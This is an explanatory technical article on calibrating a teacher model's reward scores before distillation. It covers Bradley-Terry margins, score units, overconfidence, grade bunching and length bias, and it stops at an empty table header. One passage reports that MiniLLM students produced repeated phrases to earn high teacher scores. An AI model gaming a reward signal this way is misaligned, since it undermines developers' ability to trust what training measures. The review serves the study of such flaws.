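# Calibrating a teacher's reward scores before distilling them into a student model

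## What a teacher's score is and how distillation uses it

Knowledge distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce some of the abilities of a stronger model, the teacher. In its most familiar form, the student imitates the teacher's text or the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each next token (a word or piece of a word). Distillation can also train the student to judge responses. For this, the teacher gives each response to a prompt a number, called the raw score, which should be higher for better responses. A developer turns the raw scores into targets, which are the numbers, rankings or probabilities that the student learns to match.

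The main reason to distill a teacher's scores is usually to save money. Human preference labels are expensive, and so is running a large model to grade every response. A student trained on the teacher's scores may learn to write better responses itself, or it may be a small scoring model that grades responses written by others.

Some training losses depend only on which response scored highest, while others are affected by differences as small as a tenth of a point. The same flaw in the scores can therefore be harmless under one loss and do considerable harm under another, so anyone who wants to correct the scores has to know both where they came from and how the loss uses them.

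An invented example will serve from here on. A student has written four responses to one prompt, and a teacher has scored them.

| Response | Length in characters | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 2.0 |
| B | 1,200 | 2.7 |
| C | 1,800 | 3.4 |
| D | 2,400 | 3.6 |

The scores rise with length, and nothing in the numbers themselves shows whether the longer responses are better.

### Where the scores come from

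The commonest source is a reward model, a network that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Developers usually build it by adding a single linear layer to a language model and training the result on pairs of responses that people or other models have compared. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) defines the score through such comparisons: for a given prompt, the response with the higher score is the one that the raters behind the training data would more probably prefer. The Bradley-Terry model makes the probability exact. Write r(y) for the score of response y to a fixed prompt. Then

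P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. The difference r(y₁) − r(y₂) is the margin. In the example D has a margin of 1.6 over A, which corresponds to a probability of 83%, and a margin of 0.2 over C, which corresponds to 55%. Given a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, training minimises

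−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)),

averaged over all pairs. The loss shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. Only margins appear in either formula, and so, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proved, adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes no preference probability; the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

A language model with no training as a judge can supply scores too, because it assigns a probability to any response. The log-probability of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, and since no term in the sum is above zero, long responses tend to come out lower. Dividing by the number of tokens |y| gives the average log-likelihood,

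(1/|y|) log p(y | x),

where x is the prompt. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, made the student's own average log-likelihood the quantity that preference training raises, on the ground that it approximates what guides the model when it generates text. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, took the same quantity from a teacher and used it as the teacher's score. They gave it a theoretical basis. If one treats writing as a series of decisions and interprets the model's unnormalised token scores as estimates of future reward, one can work backwards to a reward for each token. Summed over a response, the intermediate terms cancel. What remains is the log-probability of the response plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. The division by length does not follow from this derivation; Gu and colleagues added it as a correction. Nor does the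 derivation make likelihood a measure of quality. Their own example is the phrase "pros and cons", which a model may rate above "cons and pros" merely because it is more frequent in the training data.

One can remove part of this effect of familiarity by comparing a trained model with its own earlier state. Let π be the trained model and π₀ the reference model, the same model before the training in question. The log-ratio

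h(y) = log (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

is positive for responses that training made more probable and negative for those it made less so. Rafailov and colleagues started from the usual objective of reinforcement learning on preferences: maximise the expected reward, minus β times a measure of the distance between π and π₀. At the optimum of that objective the reward equals β·h(y) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Any model that has gone through preference training therefore contains an implicit reward model, and h is the way to extract its scores.

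The log-ratio and the average log-likelihood can rank responses differently. A stock phrase, for example, can have a high likelihood but a log-ratio near zero. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, raises the log-ratio of preferred responses above that of rejected ones. When Meng and colleagues checked models trained with DPO, they found that the preferred response also had the higher average log-likelihood in only about half of the training pairs.

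For the remaining source, a developer shows a large language model the prompt and the response and asks it for a grade. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) prints a typical instruction, which lists criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and calls for a short explanation followed by a score from 1 to 10. In a listwise variant, the model ranks several answers at once. Whole-number grades are coarse and produce many ties. *Z-Reward* (2026), a system for judging generated images, avoids this coarseness by averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the teacher assigns to each. If the teacher puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the score is 7.4. The smaller student then learns the whole distribution of grades.

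In *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued that language models, which are trained mainly to produce text, give biased or inconsistent grades when asked to evaluate it. They therefore relied on the consistency of the teacher's answers instead of asking it for grades. They had the teacher answer each question several times at low sampling temperatures, which make its output less random. If more than 70% of the responses gave the same final answer, they treated that answer as correct and marked every other response by whether it agreed. This works only for questions that have a final answer to extract, such as school mathematics.

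### What "calibration" can mean

The literature applies the word "calibration" to three different repairs, and a method that achieves one of them may leave the other two undone.

Calibrating can mean putting scores on a common scale, so that a 7 on one response means the same quality as a 7 on another. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this sense. Its teacher rewrites a rejected response with as few changes as possible. In one case, it corrects the Python expression L[0] to L[-1] in an answer about the last element of a list. The teacher then scores the rewrite, given the original's score as a fixed reference. This makes the second score an adjustment of the first, whereas two separate gradings might have been inconsistent.

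In statistics, calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For a score margin of 1.6, the Bradley-Terry probability is 83%, so raters should prefer the higher-scoring response in about 83% of pairs with that margin. A reward model can put every pair in the right order and still be miscalibrated. Doubling all the scores, for example, preserves the order but raises the predicted probability for these pairs to 96%.

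A third meaning is the removal of an unwanted influence. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assumed that a raw score is a sum,

r(y) = r\*(y) + b(c(y)),

where r\*(y) is the score the response deserves, c(y) is some measurable characteristic such as its length, and b is the bonus or penalty that the characteristic brings with it. To calibrate is to estimate b and subtract it. Huang and colleagues applied the idea to reward models, to the implicit rewards of DPO-trained models and to a GPT-4 judge.

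Accurate probabilities do not protect against an unwanted influence on the score. If the raters favoured long responses, a reward model could predict their choices perfectly and still pass their length bias (a change in score caused by length rather than quality) on to the student.

### From scores to training targets

The simplest way to use the scores is to keep two responses and discard the numbers. Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a separate ranking model, and took the highest-scoring as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. In the running example this makes D preferred and A rejected, and B and C drop out. The pair goes into the DPO loss, in which π is now the student:

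−log σ(β·h(y⁺) − β·h(y⁻)).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the student's implicit reward in place of r. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The weight on a pair is large when the student's implicit reward ranks the two responses in the wrong order, and it shrinks as the ranking is corrected. The loss depends on the two probabilities only through their ratio, so it can fall even while both responses become less probable, provided that the rejected one's probability falls proportionally more.

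The loss doesn't include the teacher's margin of 1.6, so the student would have received the same training signal if D had beaten A by only 0.01. Gu and colleagues objected that a pair in which one response is slightly more informative gets the same label as a pair in which one response contains harmful content. Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, also considered win-or-loss labels to carry too little information for small models with limited capacity.

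To keep the margins, one can ask the student to reproduce them. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, did so with a squared error. For any two responses to a prompt the loss is

( r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β·(h(y₁) − h(y₂)) )².

It does not matter which of the two is better, so the pairs need no labels. The loss is zero when β times the difference in the student's log-ratios equals the teacher's margin. If that holds for every pair, then r(y) − β·h(y) must be the same number for all responses to the prompt, and solving for the student gives

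π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(y)/β).

The student is the reference model with each response reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score. This is also the optimum of the reinforcement-learning objective, so supervised training reaches that optimum without reinforcement learning. Suppose the reference model gave A, B, C and D equal probability. With β = 1, their probabilities in the student would be in the proportions 8 : 17 : 34 : 41, making D about five times as probable as A. With β = 0.1, the same score margin of 1.6 would make D almost nine million times as probable as A. The solution depends on r and β only through r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A developer who switches to a reward model with a wider spread of scores therefore changes the strength of training even if every setting stays the same.

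The result assumes that the training pairs cover every prompt and every possible response, which no real dataset does. The loss still has practical advantages. The developer can compute all the scores once, before training, and the teacher can be much larger than the student. A finite margin also gives training a finite target. DPO treats each preference label as certain, which corresponds to an infinite margin under the Bradley-Terry model. For a simplified case in which no response appears in more than one pair, Fisch and colleagues proved that, for any β, the DPO loss approaches its minimum only as the student's odds for the preferred response, relative to the reference model's, go to infinity.

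Gu and colleagues went from pairs to whole lists. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of n responses by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of the ranking y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, from best to worst, is the product over k = 1, …, n of

exp(β·r(yₖ)) / ( exp(β·r(yₖ)) + exp(β·r(yₖ₊₁)) + … + exp(β·r(yₙ)) ).

In this formula β multiplies the scores. With β = 1, the order D, C, B, A has a probability of about 16% in the running example, the order C, D, B, A about 14%, and the complete reversal less than 1%. A student that matches this distribution learns that D and C are close to a tie and that A is probably the worst. Gu and colleagues computed one such distribution from the teacher's scores and another from the student's, and trained the student to reduce the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them, a symmetric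 measure of how much two distributions differ. They also tried a simpler version that trains only on the ranking obtained by sorting the scores, which discards the margins between them. The number of rankings grows factorially, from 24 for four responses to 40,320 for eight, so they split longer lists into smaller batches.

All of these targets apply to complete responses. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher's probabilities supply feedback on each token. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) takes this feedback from two copies of the teacher, one from before DPO training and one from after it. At each position in the student's text, every candidate token is scored by the logarithm of its probability after DPO divided by its probability before, and the student shifts probability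 towards tokens that DPO made more likely in the teacher. A second loss term trains the student to imitate good responses, which preserves its basic abilities. Because the student's probabilities at a position sum to one, adding the same constant to every token's score there has no effect on training, and only the differences between scores matter. Kwon and colleagues kept the DPO pair and added an auxiliary reward from the teacher's value function (an estimate of how well a partly written response will turn out), constructed to leave DPO's optimal policy unchanged.

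### When the student is itself a reward model

The student can also be a scorer. In a common recipe, a large language model picks the better response in each pair, and a small reward model trains on those choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. Zhou and colleagues replaced the choices with graded scores and the loss with a squared error between the student's margin and the teacher's. Their loss has the same form as that of Fisch and colleagues, except that it needs no log-ratio or β because the student already outputs a score.

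Other projects train the student on the score itself. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter teacher that rated the quality of code files and a half-billion-parameter student that learned to predict those ratings as numbers between 0 and 1. The developers wanted to screen large numbers of software repositories at roughly a hundredth of the cost, and they cared more about preserving the ranking than about reproducing each rating. But a fixed cutoff depends on the absolute level of the ratings, so if they all drift up by 0.1, some files that should have failed will pass.

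Absolute level can also matter in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trained their reward model with a pairwise loss together with a classification loss that pushes correct responses above zero and incorrect ones below it. When they used the model to train the student, they capped the reward at zero for a response whose final answer disagreed with the teacher's, and gave −5 to a response with no recognisable answer. Shifting all the model's scores by two points would change the meaning of both rules. *Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025) describes 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on the scores of much larger teachers. Their outputs, which lie between 0 and 1, are combined with separate rewards for accuracy and format, so the unit of the score affects how much it weighs against the other rewards.

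Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method, removes some of this dependence by comparing several responses to the same prompt and normalising their rewards within the group. *SeekJudge* (2026), which describes a reward system for computer-using agents, explains that a constant offset in the score therefore cancels, and a change of scale only alters the score's weight relative to the other parts of the reward.

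### Order, margins and absolute level

| Use of the score | What the student learns from | What must be right in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the best and worst response | One preferred and one rejected response | Order, at the top and bottom only |
| Training on the sorted list | One ranking | Order of all responses |
| Squared-error matching, for a language model or a reward model | Differences between scores | Margins |
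| Plackett-Luce distribution | Probabilities of all rankings | Margins |
| Token-level feedback | Log-ratios of candidate tokens | Margins between tokens at one position |
| Small reward model trained on binary choices | One label per pair | Order within each pair |
| Small reward model trained on the score itself | One number per response | Absolute level |
| Filtering with a fixed cutoff | Responses that pass | Absolute level |
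| Reinforcement learning with rewards normalised per prompt | Rewards relative to the group | Margins, relative to the spread of the group |

For the method in the top row, rescaling the scores within a prompt doesn't change what the student learns from the best and worst responses, as long as the order is preserved. If we subtract the mean from the four scores in the example, divide them by their standard deviation, or multiply them all by ten, D is still the highest and A the lowest, so DPO receives the same pair. The exception is a pipeline that also discards pairs with a small margin, as Zhou and colleagues did with their rewritten responses, because rescaling can move a pair across the threshold.

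A length correction changes each response's score by a different amount, so it can change their order. Huang and colleagues deducted 0.001 points per character as one baseline in their experiments. In the example, that deduction leaves A with 1.4, B with 1.5, C with 1.6 and D with 1.2. C is now the preferred response, and D, which had the highest raw score, is now the rejected one.

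## Why the zero, unit and confidence of a score can mislead

Deducting 0.001 points per character assumes that a point has a fixed size. If another reward model had given the same four responses 20, 27, 34 and 36, D would have stayed in first place after the deduction. That reward model would not necessarily be faulty, because teachers differ in the size of a point, the position of zero and how much confidence a one-point margin deserves.

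### A separate zero for each prompt

Because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on margins, a reward model that scores the four responses 102.0, 102.7, 103.4 and 103.6 fits the preference data exactly as well as the original. The added constant, here 100, can differ from one prompt to the next. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, describe a reward model as a large number of Bradley-Terry models, one per prompt, that share a single set of parameters. Each has its own free constant. Suppose the best response to another prompt scores 1.5. No rater compared it with A, which scored 2.0, so it may well be the better response, but a cutoff at 1.8 would discard it and keep A. One network computes all the scores, so similar prompts probably have similar constants, but the preference data do not determine the constants. For the same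 reason, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, a single score is not a probability that the response is correct. An application that needs one has to add a conversion step.

The free constant can also distort estimates of a reward's uncertainty. A common method is to train several scoring heads on the same data and take the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose one head gives A and D scores of 2.0 and 3.6, and another gives them 5.0 and 6.6. Both heads give a margin of 1.6, yet the standard deviation for each response is 2.1. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, deals with this by penalising (r(y⁺) + r(y⁻))², which pulls the average score of each training pair towards zero. This zero is only a convention, because the penalty pulls a pair of excellent responses and a pair of poor ones towards the same average.

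Fisch and colleagues encountered constant differences between reward models when they trained a student against the least favourable of several. They removed these differences by subtracting the reference model's average from each reward.

### What sets the unit

The unit is less free than the zero, because doubling all the scores does change the loss. If a fraction p of raters prefer y₁ to y₂, the expected loss is lowest when the margin equals

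log(p / (1 − p)).

For p = 83% this gives the margin of 1.6 between D and A. A point therefore measures agreement among raters. A large margin can mean a large difference in quality or a small one that nearly everyone notices.

Errors in the labels shrink the margins. If 10% of the labels, chosen at random, are reversed, the best-fitting margin between D and A falls from 1.6 to about 1.2, the one between D and C falls from 0.2 to 0.16, and a margin of 5 falls to 2.1. At this error rate, no margin can exceed log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Because noise shrinks large margins proportionally more than small ones, multiplying one reward model's margins by a constant may not reproduce those of a model trained on data of different quality.

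Longer training has the opposite effect and tends to widen the margins, because the gradient on a pair is proportional to σ(−margin), which shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Hong and colleagues examined where in the network this growth occurs. A reward model's score is the length of the final layer's weight vector times the length of the hidden state (the network's internal representation of prompt and response) times the cosine of the angle between them. In four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the weight vector's length stayed close to its initial value of 1. In the two 3-billion-parameter models whose training they followed step by step, the distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses kept increasing, as did the variance of that distance. A developer who stops training at a different point will probably get a different unit from the same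 data.

Regularisation, meaning extra terms or limits that restrain what a model learns, changes the unit again. Hong and colleagues penalised the average score of each batch for departing from zero and obtained hidden states whose lengths varied much less. They compared this with other modified losses, some of which redefine the unit. A hinge loss stops widening a margin once it reaches a value m, which the developer chooses and which therefore sets the scale. Another loss divides the margin by √(r(y⁺)² + r(y⁻)²) before applying the logistic function. Multiplying both scores by ten then leaves the loss unchanged, so the unit is as arbitrary as the zero is under Bradley-Terry.

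### Infinite margins and overconfidence

When p = 1, log(p/(1 − p)) is infinite. If one response always wins in the data, every increase in its margin lowers the loss, from 0.18 at a margin of 1.6 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. Fisch and colleagues point out that β can slow the growth of a DPO-trained student's margin, but the margin still tends to infinity.

Preference data are usually unanimous, because datasets typically contain only one label per pair, or a few at most, and a single label is always unanimous. With one label, a pair on which raters would split 55 to 45 looks as certain as a pair on which they would all agree.

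A reward model has some protection against this. It applies the same parameters to every pair, so opposite labels on similar pairs hold its margins down. Fisch and colleagues also noted that its scores are real numbers, which keeps the implied probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, but this is a weak guarantee because a margin of 10 already implies a probability of 99.995%. A teacher whose scores are log-ratios from DPO training is more exposed, because DPO fits those log-ratios directly to the labels.

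Measurements of miscalibration vary widely. The usual statistic, expected calibration error, groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gaps between that probability and the observed frequency in each group. *RewardUQ* reports errors below 0.1 (ten percentage points) for reward models built on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B and tested on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs. The smaller models gave mostly probabilities near 0.5, and were slightly overconfident when they gave probabilities further from it. Larger models improved less than their size would suggest on a score that combines accuracy with confidence, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence. The test conditions were favourable because the researchers had chosen their training settings partly for low calibration error.

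*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a much larger error of 26.7% for its baseline, the language model Qwen-2.5-32B, and errors of 10.6% and 5.2% for two versions of a reward model trained to predict ordered grades. These figures are not directly comparable with those from *RewardUQ* because they concern three tiers of quality (bad, normal and good) rather than the probability of winning a comparison. *WildReward* (2026) reports an error of only 2.8%, but it measured this on half of the test pairs after fitting a multiplier and an offset for the margins on the other half. Its margins can evidently be converted into calibrated probabilities when labelled pairs from the same source are available, but it remains unclear how far off they were before the conversion.

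### Grades that bunch together

Language models that grade responses on a fixed scale tend to have the opposite fault of scoring good and bad responses too close together. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models grade the preferred and the rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts, ten times per response. On a scale from 1 to 10, preferred responses often averaged above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model built for judging, gave rejected responses averages between 7 and 8.

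The result is many ties. Girrbach and colleagues measured how often each judge agreed with GPT-4's preferences, once counting ties as failures and once as successes. The difference between the two rates is the share of ties.

| Judge and scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Rejected response higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
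| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A finer scale helped Llama 70B, the stronger judge. Its share of ties fell by about 15 points, and 11 of those points became correct orderings. InternLM2.5's share of ties fell by 35 points, but correct and incorrect orderings rose almost equally, about as they would if each tie were broken by a coin toss.

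The grades were also unstable. The share of individual grades that matched the most frequent of the ten was 70 to 80% for the most consistent judges and 40 to 50% for the least consistent. When most grades lie within a point or two of each other, a one-point margin may be just sampling noise, but a student trained to match margins learns it anyway. The student also treats every tie as a target of zero, so it is trained to keep the reference model's odds between the two responses. If a judge gave A a 7 and B, C and D an 8 each, the student would learn to avoid A but nothing about how B, C and D compare.

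Some judges bunch their grades more than others. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which used language models to grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems, found that two GPT-OSS models spread their grades over much of the range from 1 to 10, whereas two Qwen3 models gave grades clustered near 10. An 8 would therefore be a good grade from a GPT-OSS model but a poor one from a Qwen3 model. The wording of the instruction also changed the scale but had little effect on the ranking. After averaging 64 grades per solution from the GPT-OSS judges, rank correlations between different instructions were above 0.9. The ranking therefore seems more stable than the scale, at least after that much averaging.

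The judge's probabilities still contain some of the lost information. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that taking only the most probable grade can make two different assessments look identical. Suppose a judge puts 51% on a 7 and 49% on an 8 for one response, and 51% on a 7 and 49% on a 6 for another. Both receive a 7, but their probability-weighted averages are about 7.5 and 6.5. These averages reduce ties, but probabilities can also bunch together. When Girrbach and colleagues asked judges whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score, most scores were close to 0 or 1 and correlated less well with reference ratings.

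Reward models rarely produce exact ties. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) tested four leading reward models on a benchmark subset about ties and found them oversensitive, giving different scores to responses that deserved the same one. The paper treated scores as equivalent when they lay within 10% of the spread for that prompt. In the running example, if the spread is the full range of 1.6, any difference below 0.16 would count as a tie, and D's lead of 0.2 over C would be only slightly too large to count as one.

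### The unit acts as a second β

In margin matching, multiplying every score by a number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. The table shows the size of this effect in the running example, again with a reference model that gives the four responses equal probability. The student's probabilities are then a softmax over the scores, so each response's probability is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of all four exponentiated scores.

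| Scores multiplied by | Same as raw scores with β = | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 23% | 24% | 26% | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 8% | 17% | 34% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 12% | 88% |

The ranking is the same in every row, but the first student is barely distinguishable from the reference model and the last almost never writes A or B. A value of β copied from another experiment is therefore of little use unless the unit of that experiment's teacher is also known. Fisch and colleagues tried seven values between 0.01 and 100 and chose among them on validation data. Such a search compensates for the unit of any single teacher.

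When the student is itself a reward model, there may be no β to tune. In Zhou and colleagues' loss, the teacher's margin in grades becomes the student's margin in points. If someone later read that as a Bradley-Terry margin, the student's confidence would depend on the scale chosen in the grading instruction. A lead of 3 grades on a scale from 1 to 10 would imply a preference probability of 95%, while the same judgement on a scale from 1 to 100 might give a lead of 30 and a probability of almost exactly 100%.

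### Pooling prompts and teachers

A single β cannot correct for several units at once. Suppose one teacher scores D 1.6 points above A, and a second, which grades from 1 to 100, scores it 16 points above. At the start of training the student equals the reference model and all its log-ratios are zero, so the squared errors are the squared margins, 2.56 and 256. The second teacher contributes a hundred times as much to the loss and ten times as much to the gradient. If instead the first scores D 1.6 points above A and the second scores A 5 points above D, the total squared error is smallest at the average, a margin of 1.7 in favour of A. The student is then trained to favour A even if 5 points is a small difference on the second teacher's scale.

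A single teacher can cause the same imbalance when its scores spread more widely on some prompts than on others. The prompts with the widest spread then dominate training, whether or not the differences between their responses matter most.

*Two is better than one* (2026) measured the effect in reinforcement learning with two rewards that a model derives from its own outputs. One is based on votes among groups of similar answers and lies between 0 and 1. The other measures the model's certainty, and its range depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. When the researchers added the raw rewards and normalised the sum, the certainty reward dominated the gradient on each token by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy fell. Normalising the sum could not have corrected this, because dividing a total by one number leaves the proportions of its parts unchanged. The researchers therefore normalised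 each reward separately before adding them. These rewards did not come from a teacher, but the same arithmetic applies to a teacher's scores.

Other developers also rescale scores before combining or comparing them, but they group the scores differently. *DARC* (2026) standardises each reward model's scores within a prompt, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) standardises its auxiliary rewards within a training batch, and *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) maps each reward model's scores over a whole dataset onto the range from 0 to 1. Rescaling once over a whole dataset gives every teacher the same range but leaves each prompt's arbitrary zero in place.

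## Why a response's length changes its score

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt, or multiplying them by the same positive number, does not change the order of the responses. Length can change the order, and its effect differs between scoring methods. A log-likelihood summed over tokens favours short responses. Most of the leading reward models of 2024 favoured long ones, and several newer models penalise long answers even when they are correct.

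### Sums and averages of log-likelihood

Suppose a language model serves as the teacher and scores two responses. The first has 200 tokens with a mean log-probability of −0.6, and the second has 400 tokens with a mean of −0.5. The sums are

200 × (−0.6) = −120 and 400 × (−0.5) = −200.

The first response wins by 80 points on the sum, although its tokens were less predictable on average. The Bradley-Terry model converts that margin to a probability of nearly 100%. On the average, the second response wins by only 0.1, which gives a probability of 52.5%. Dividing by length therefore changes the scale of the scores as well as their order, so a multiplier that suits sums will be far too small for averages.

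Length also affects the average. Extra tokens raise it whenever they are more predictable than the earlier tokens were on average. If the first response adds 100 tokens, at −0.1 each, that only repeat what it has already said, its sum falls slightly to −130, but its average rises to −130/300, or −0.43. It now scores higher than the second response. Boilerplate and long quotations from the prompt can also raise the average. A one-word answer can score too low, because its average rests on one or two tokens that may be hard to predict even when the answer is good.

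In *MiniLLM*, an early method of on-policy distillation, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that their students, especially the small ones, sometimes produced repeated phrases that earned high scores from the teacher. Dividing scores by length does not solve this problem, which they addressed by mixing some of the teacher's probabilities into the student's when sampling text for training.

The log-ratio h, the score extracted from a DPO-trained teacher, subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the teacher's. This cancels most of the penalty that each extra token brings, but h is still a sum over tokens, so a longer response can score higher or lower depending on how training changed its tokens' log-probabilities. If training raised them by 0.01 per token on average, h is 2 for a response of 200 tokens and 4 for one of 400, while a decrease of the same size gives −2 and −4.

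### When the student trains on the sum

Leaving out the division by response length can make a student's responses longer or shorter, depending on how the training loss uses the summed reward. Meng and colleagues reported in 2024 that omitting the division from their loss made the student write longer and worse responses. Gu, Dong and colleagues reported that a summed reward drove their student towards short responses, some of them empty.

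In the loss of Meng and colleagues, the preferred response is given in the data, and training adjusts the student's log-likelihoods to match that preference. Suppose the preferred response is the longer of the two above, and the student's log-likelihoods are the ones in the example. With sums, the preferred response starts 80 points behind. If the rejected response keeps its probability, the preferred one's mean log-probability has to rise from −0.5 to −0.3 just to draw level. With averages, the pair is in the right order from the start. If the shorter response is preferred instead, the sum already favours it by 80 points, so the loss is practically zero and the student learns almost nothing from the pair. When sums are used, pairs in which the longer response is preferred therefore dominate training and push up the probability of long sequences.

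In *MiniLLM*, the student writes a response, and its reward at each position is the sum of log(p/q) over the remaining tokens, where p is the teacher's probability for the token and q is the student's. On text the student samples, log(p/q) is negative on average unless the two models agree exactly. Each additional token therefore tends to lower the sum, and the student can avoid a lower reward by stopping early. Gu, Dong and colleagues divided the sum by the number of remaining tokens to remove this incentive.

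In *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, Gu and colleagues say they divide the log-likelihood by length to avoid a bias towards longer sequences, and they cite both of the earlier papers. That reason applies to the training loss of Meng and colleagues. But the score from Gu and colleagues' teacher is a fixed number that the student tries to match, and without the division, this score would favour shorter sequences. If the responses to a prompt differed much in length, a teacher using the undivided sum would put nearly all its probability on rankings that begin with the shortest response, unless the average log-likelihoods per token were also very different.

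### How reward models learn length

A reward model learns to connect score with length from preference data. Its score is not a sum over tokens, so it is not tied to length by construction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies, covering different collection methods, in which annotators tended to choose the longer response. A reward model can learn the connection even when this tendency is weak. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets and measured the correlation between score and length within sets of eight responses to the same prompt.

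| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer response preferred | Accuracy of the reward model | Mean correlation of score and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical answers | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Prompts written to produce a good and a bad response | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

On WebGPT the longer response won only 55.7% of the time, yet the correlation between length and reward score was 0.72. These figures are compatible because a correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes with length, not how many points length is worth. A reward model that could use only which response was longer would do best to give that response a margin of log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points. This bonus is small, but it can account for most of the variation in scores if the model has learned little else. The accuracy on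 WebGPT suggests that this was the case, since the reward model did only about six percentage points better than a rule that always picks the longer response.

Singhal and colleagues recorded the margin of every training pair over several rounds of training to see how the models came to rely on length. Most margins stayed near zero, so the models learned little from most of the data. The preferred response was usually the longer one in pairs with large positive margins, and the shorter one in pairs that a model got confidently wrong. The models had apparently learned a rule about length from a minority of easy pairs and then applied it to the rest.

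Removing the imbalance from the data did not always help. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at every difference in length. The correlation fell to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack but only to 0.62 on RLCD, and accuracy dropped by seven to nine points on all three datasets. Something that accompanies length must therefore have sustained the correlation on RLCD.

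Newer reward models also represent length in a form that their final layer can easily use. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, trained a linear classifier to tell whether a correct solution was verbose or concise from the hidden state that feeds a reward model's final layer. The classifier separated the two almost perfectly for four recent reward models. Since the final layer is also linear, it can add or subtract points for verbosity without further computation.

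### How strong the effect is

In the broadest measurement, Huang and colleagues found that the absolute rank correlation between score and length in characters averaged 0.293 across 33 reward models on RewardBench, with wide variation between models. This average doesn't show the direction of the correlation, and some models preferred shorter responses. They also looked more closely at the ten leading reward models of August 2024 and found a strong length bias in eight. These eight gave a language model very different win rates depending on whether it was told to be detailed or concise, and they did badly on 17 pairs designed to expose length bias.

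Fein and colleagues ran a more controlled test on five reward models, four of them recent. For each school mathematics problem, they took a correct solution of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a verbose rewrite of the correct one averaging 477 words. They then counted how often each model scored the correct solution higher than the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins |
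|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the older model) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, and it succeeded on verbose correct solutions because of their length. The four recent models did 7 to 25 points worse when the correct solution was verbose. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues interpret the result as overcorrection. The penalties were large enough that some correct solutions scored below incorrect ones, though a mild penalty would be reasonable for a rewrite that adds 300 words to a finished solution.

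On ordinary data from RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench, the scores of the four recent models rise with length instead of falling. The next table compares the rank correlation over all RewardBench 2 responses with two averages of per-prompt correlations. To compute the per-prompt correlations, a small language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2, all prompts together | AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions), within prompts | School mathematics, within prompts |
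|---|---|---|---|
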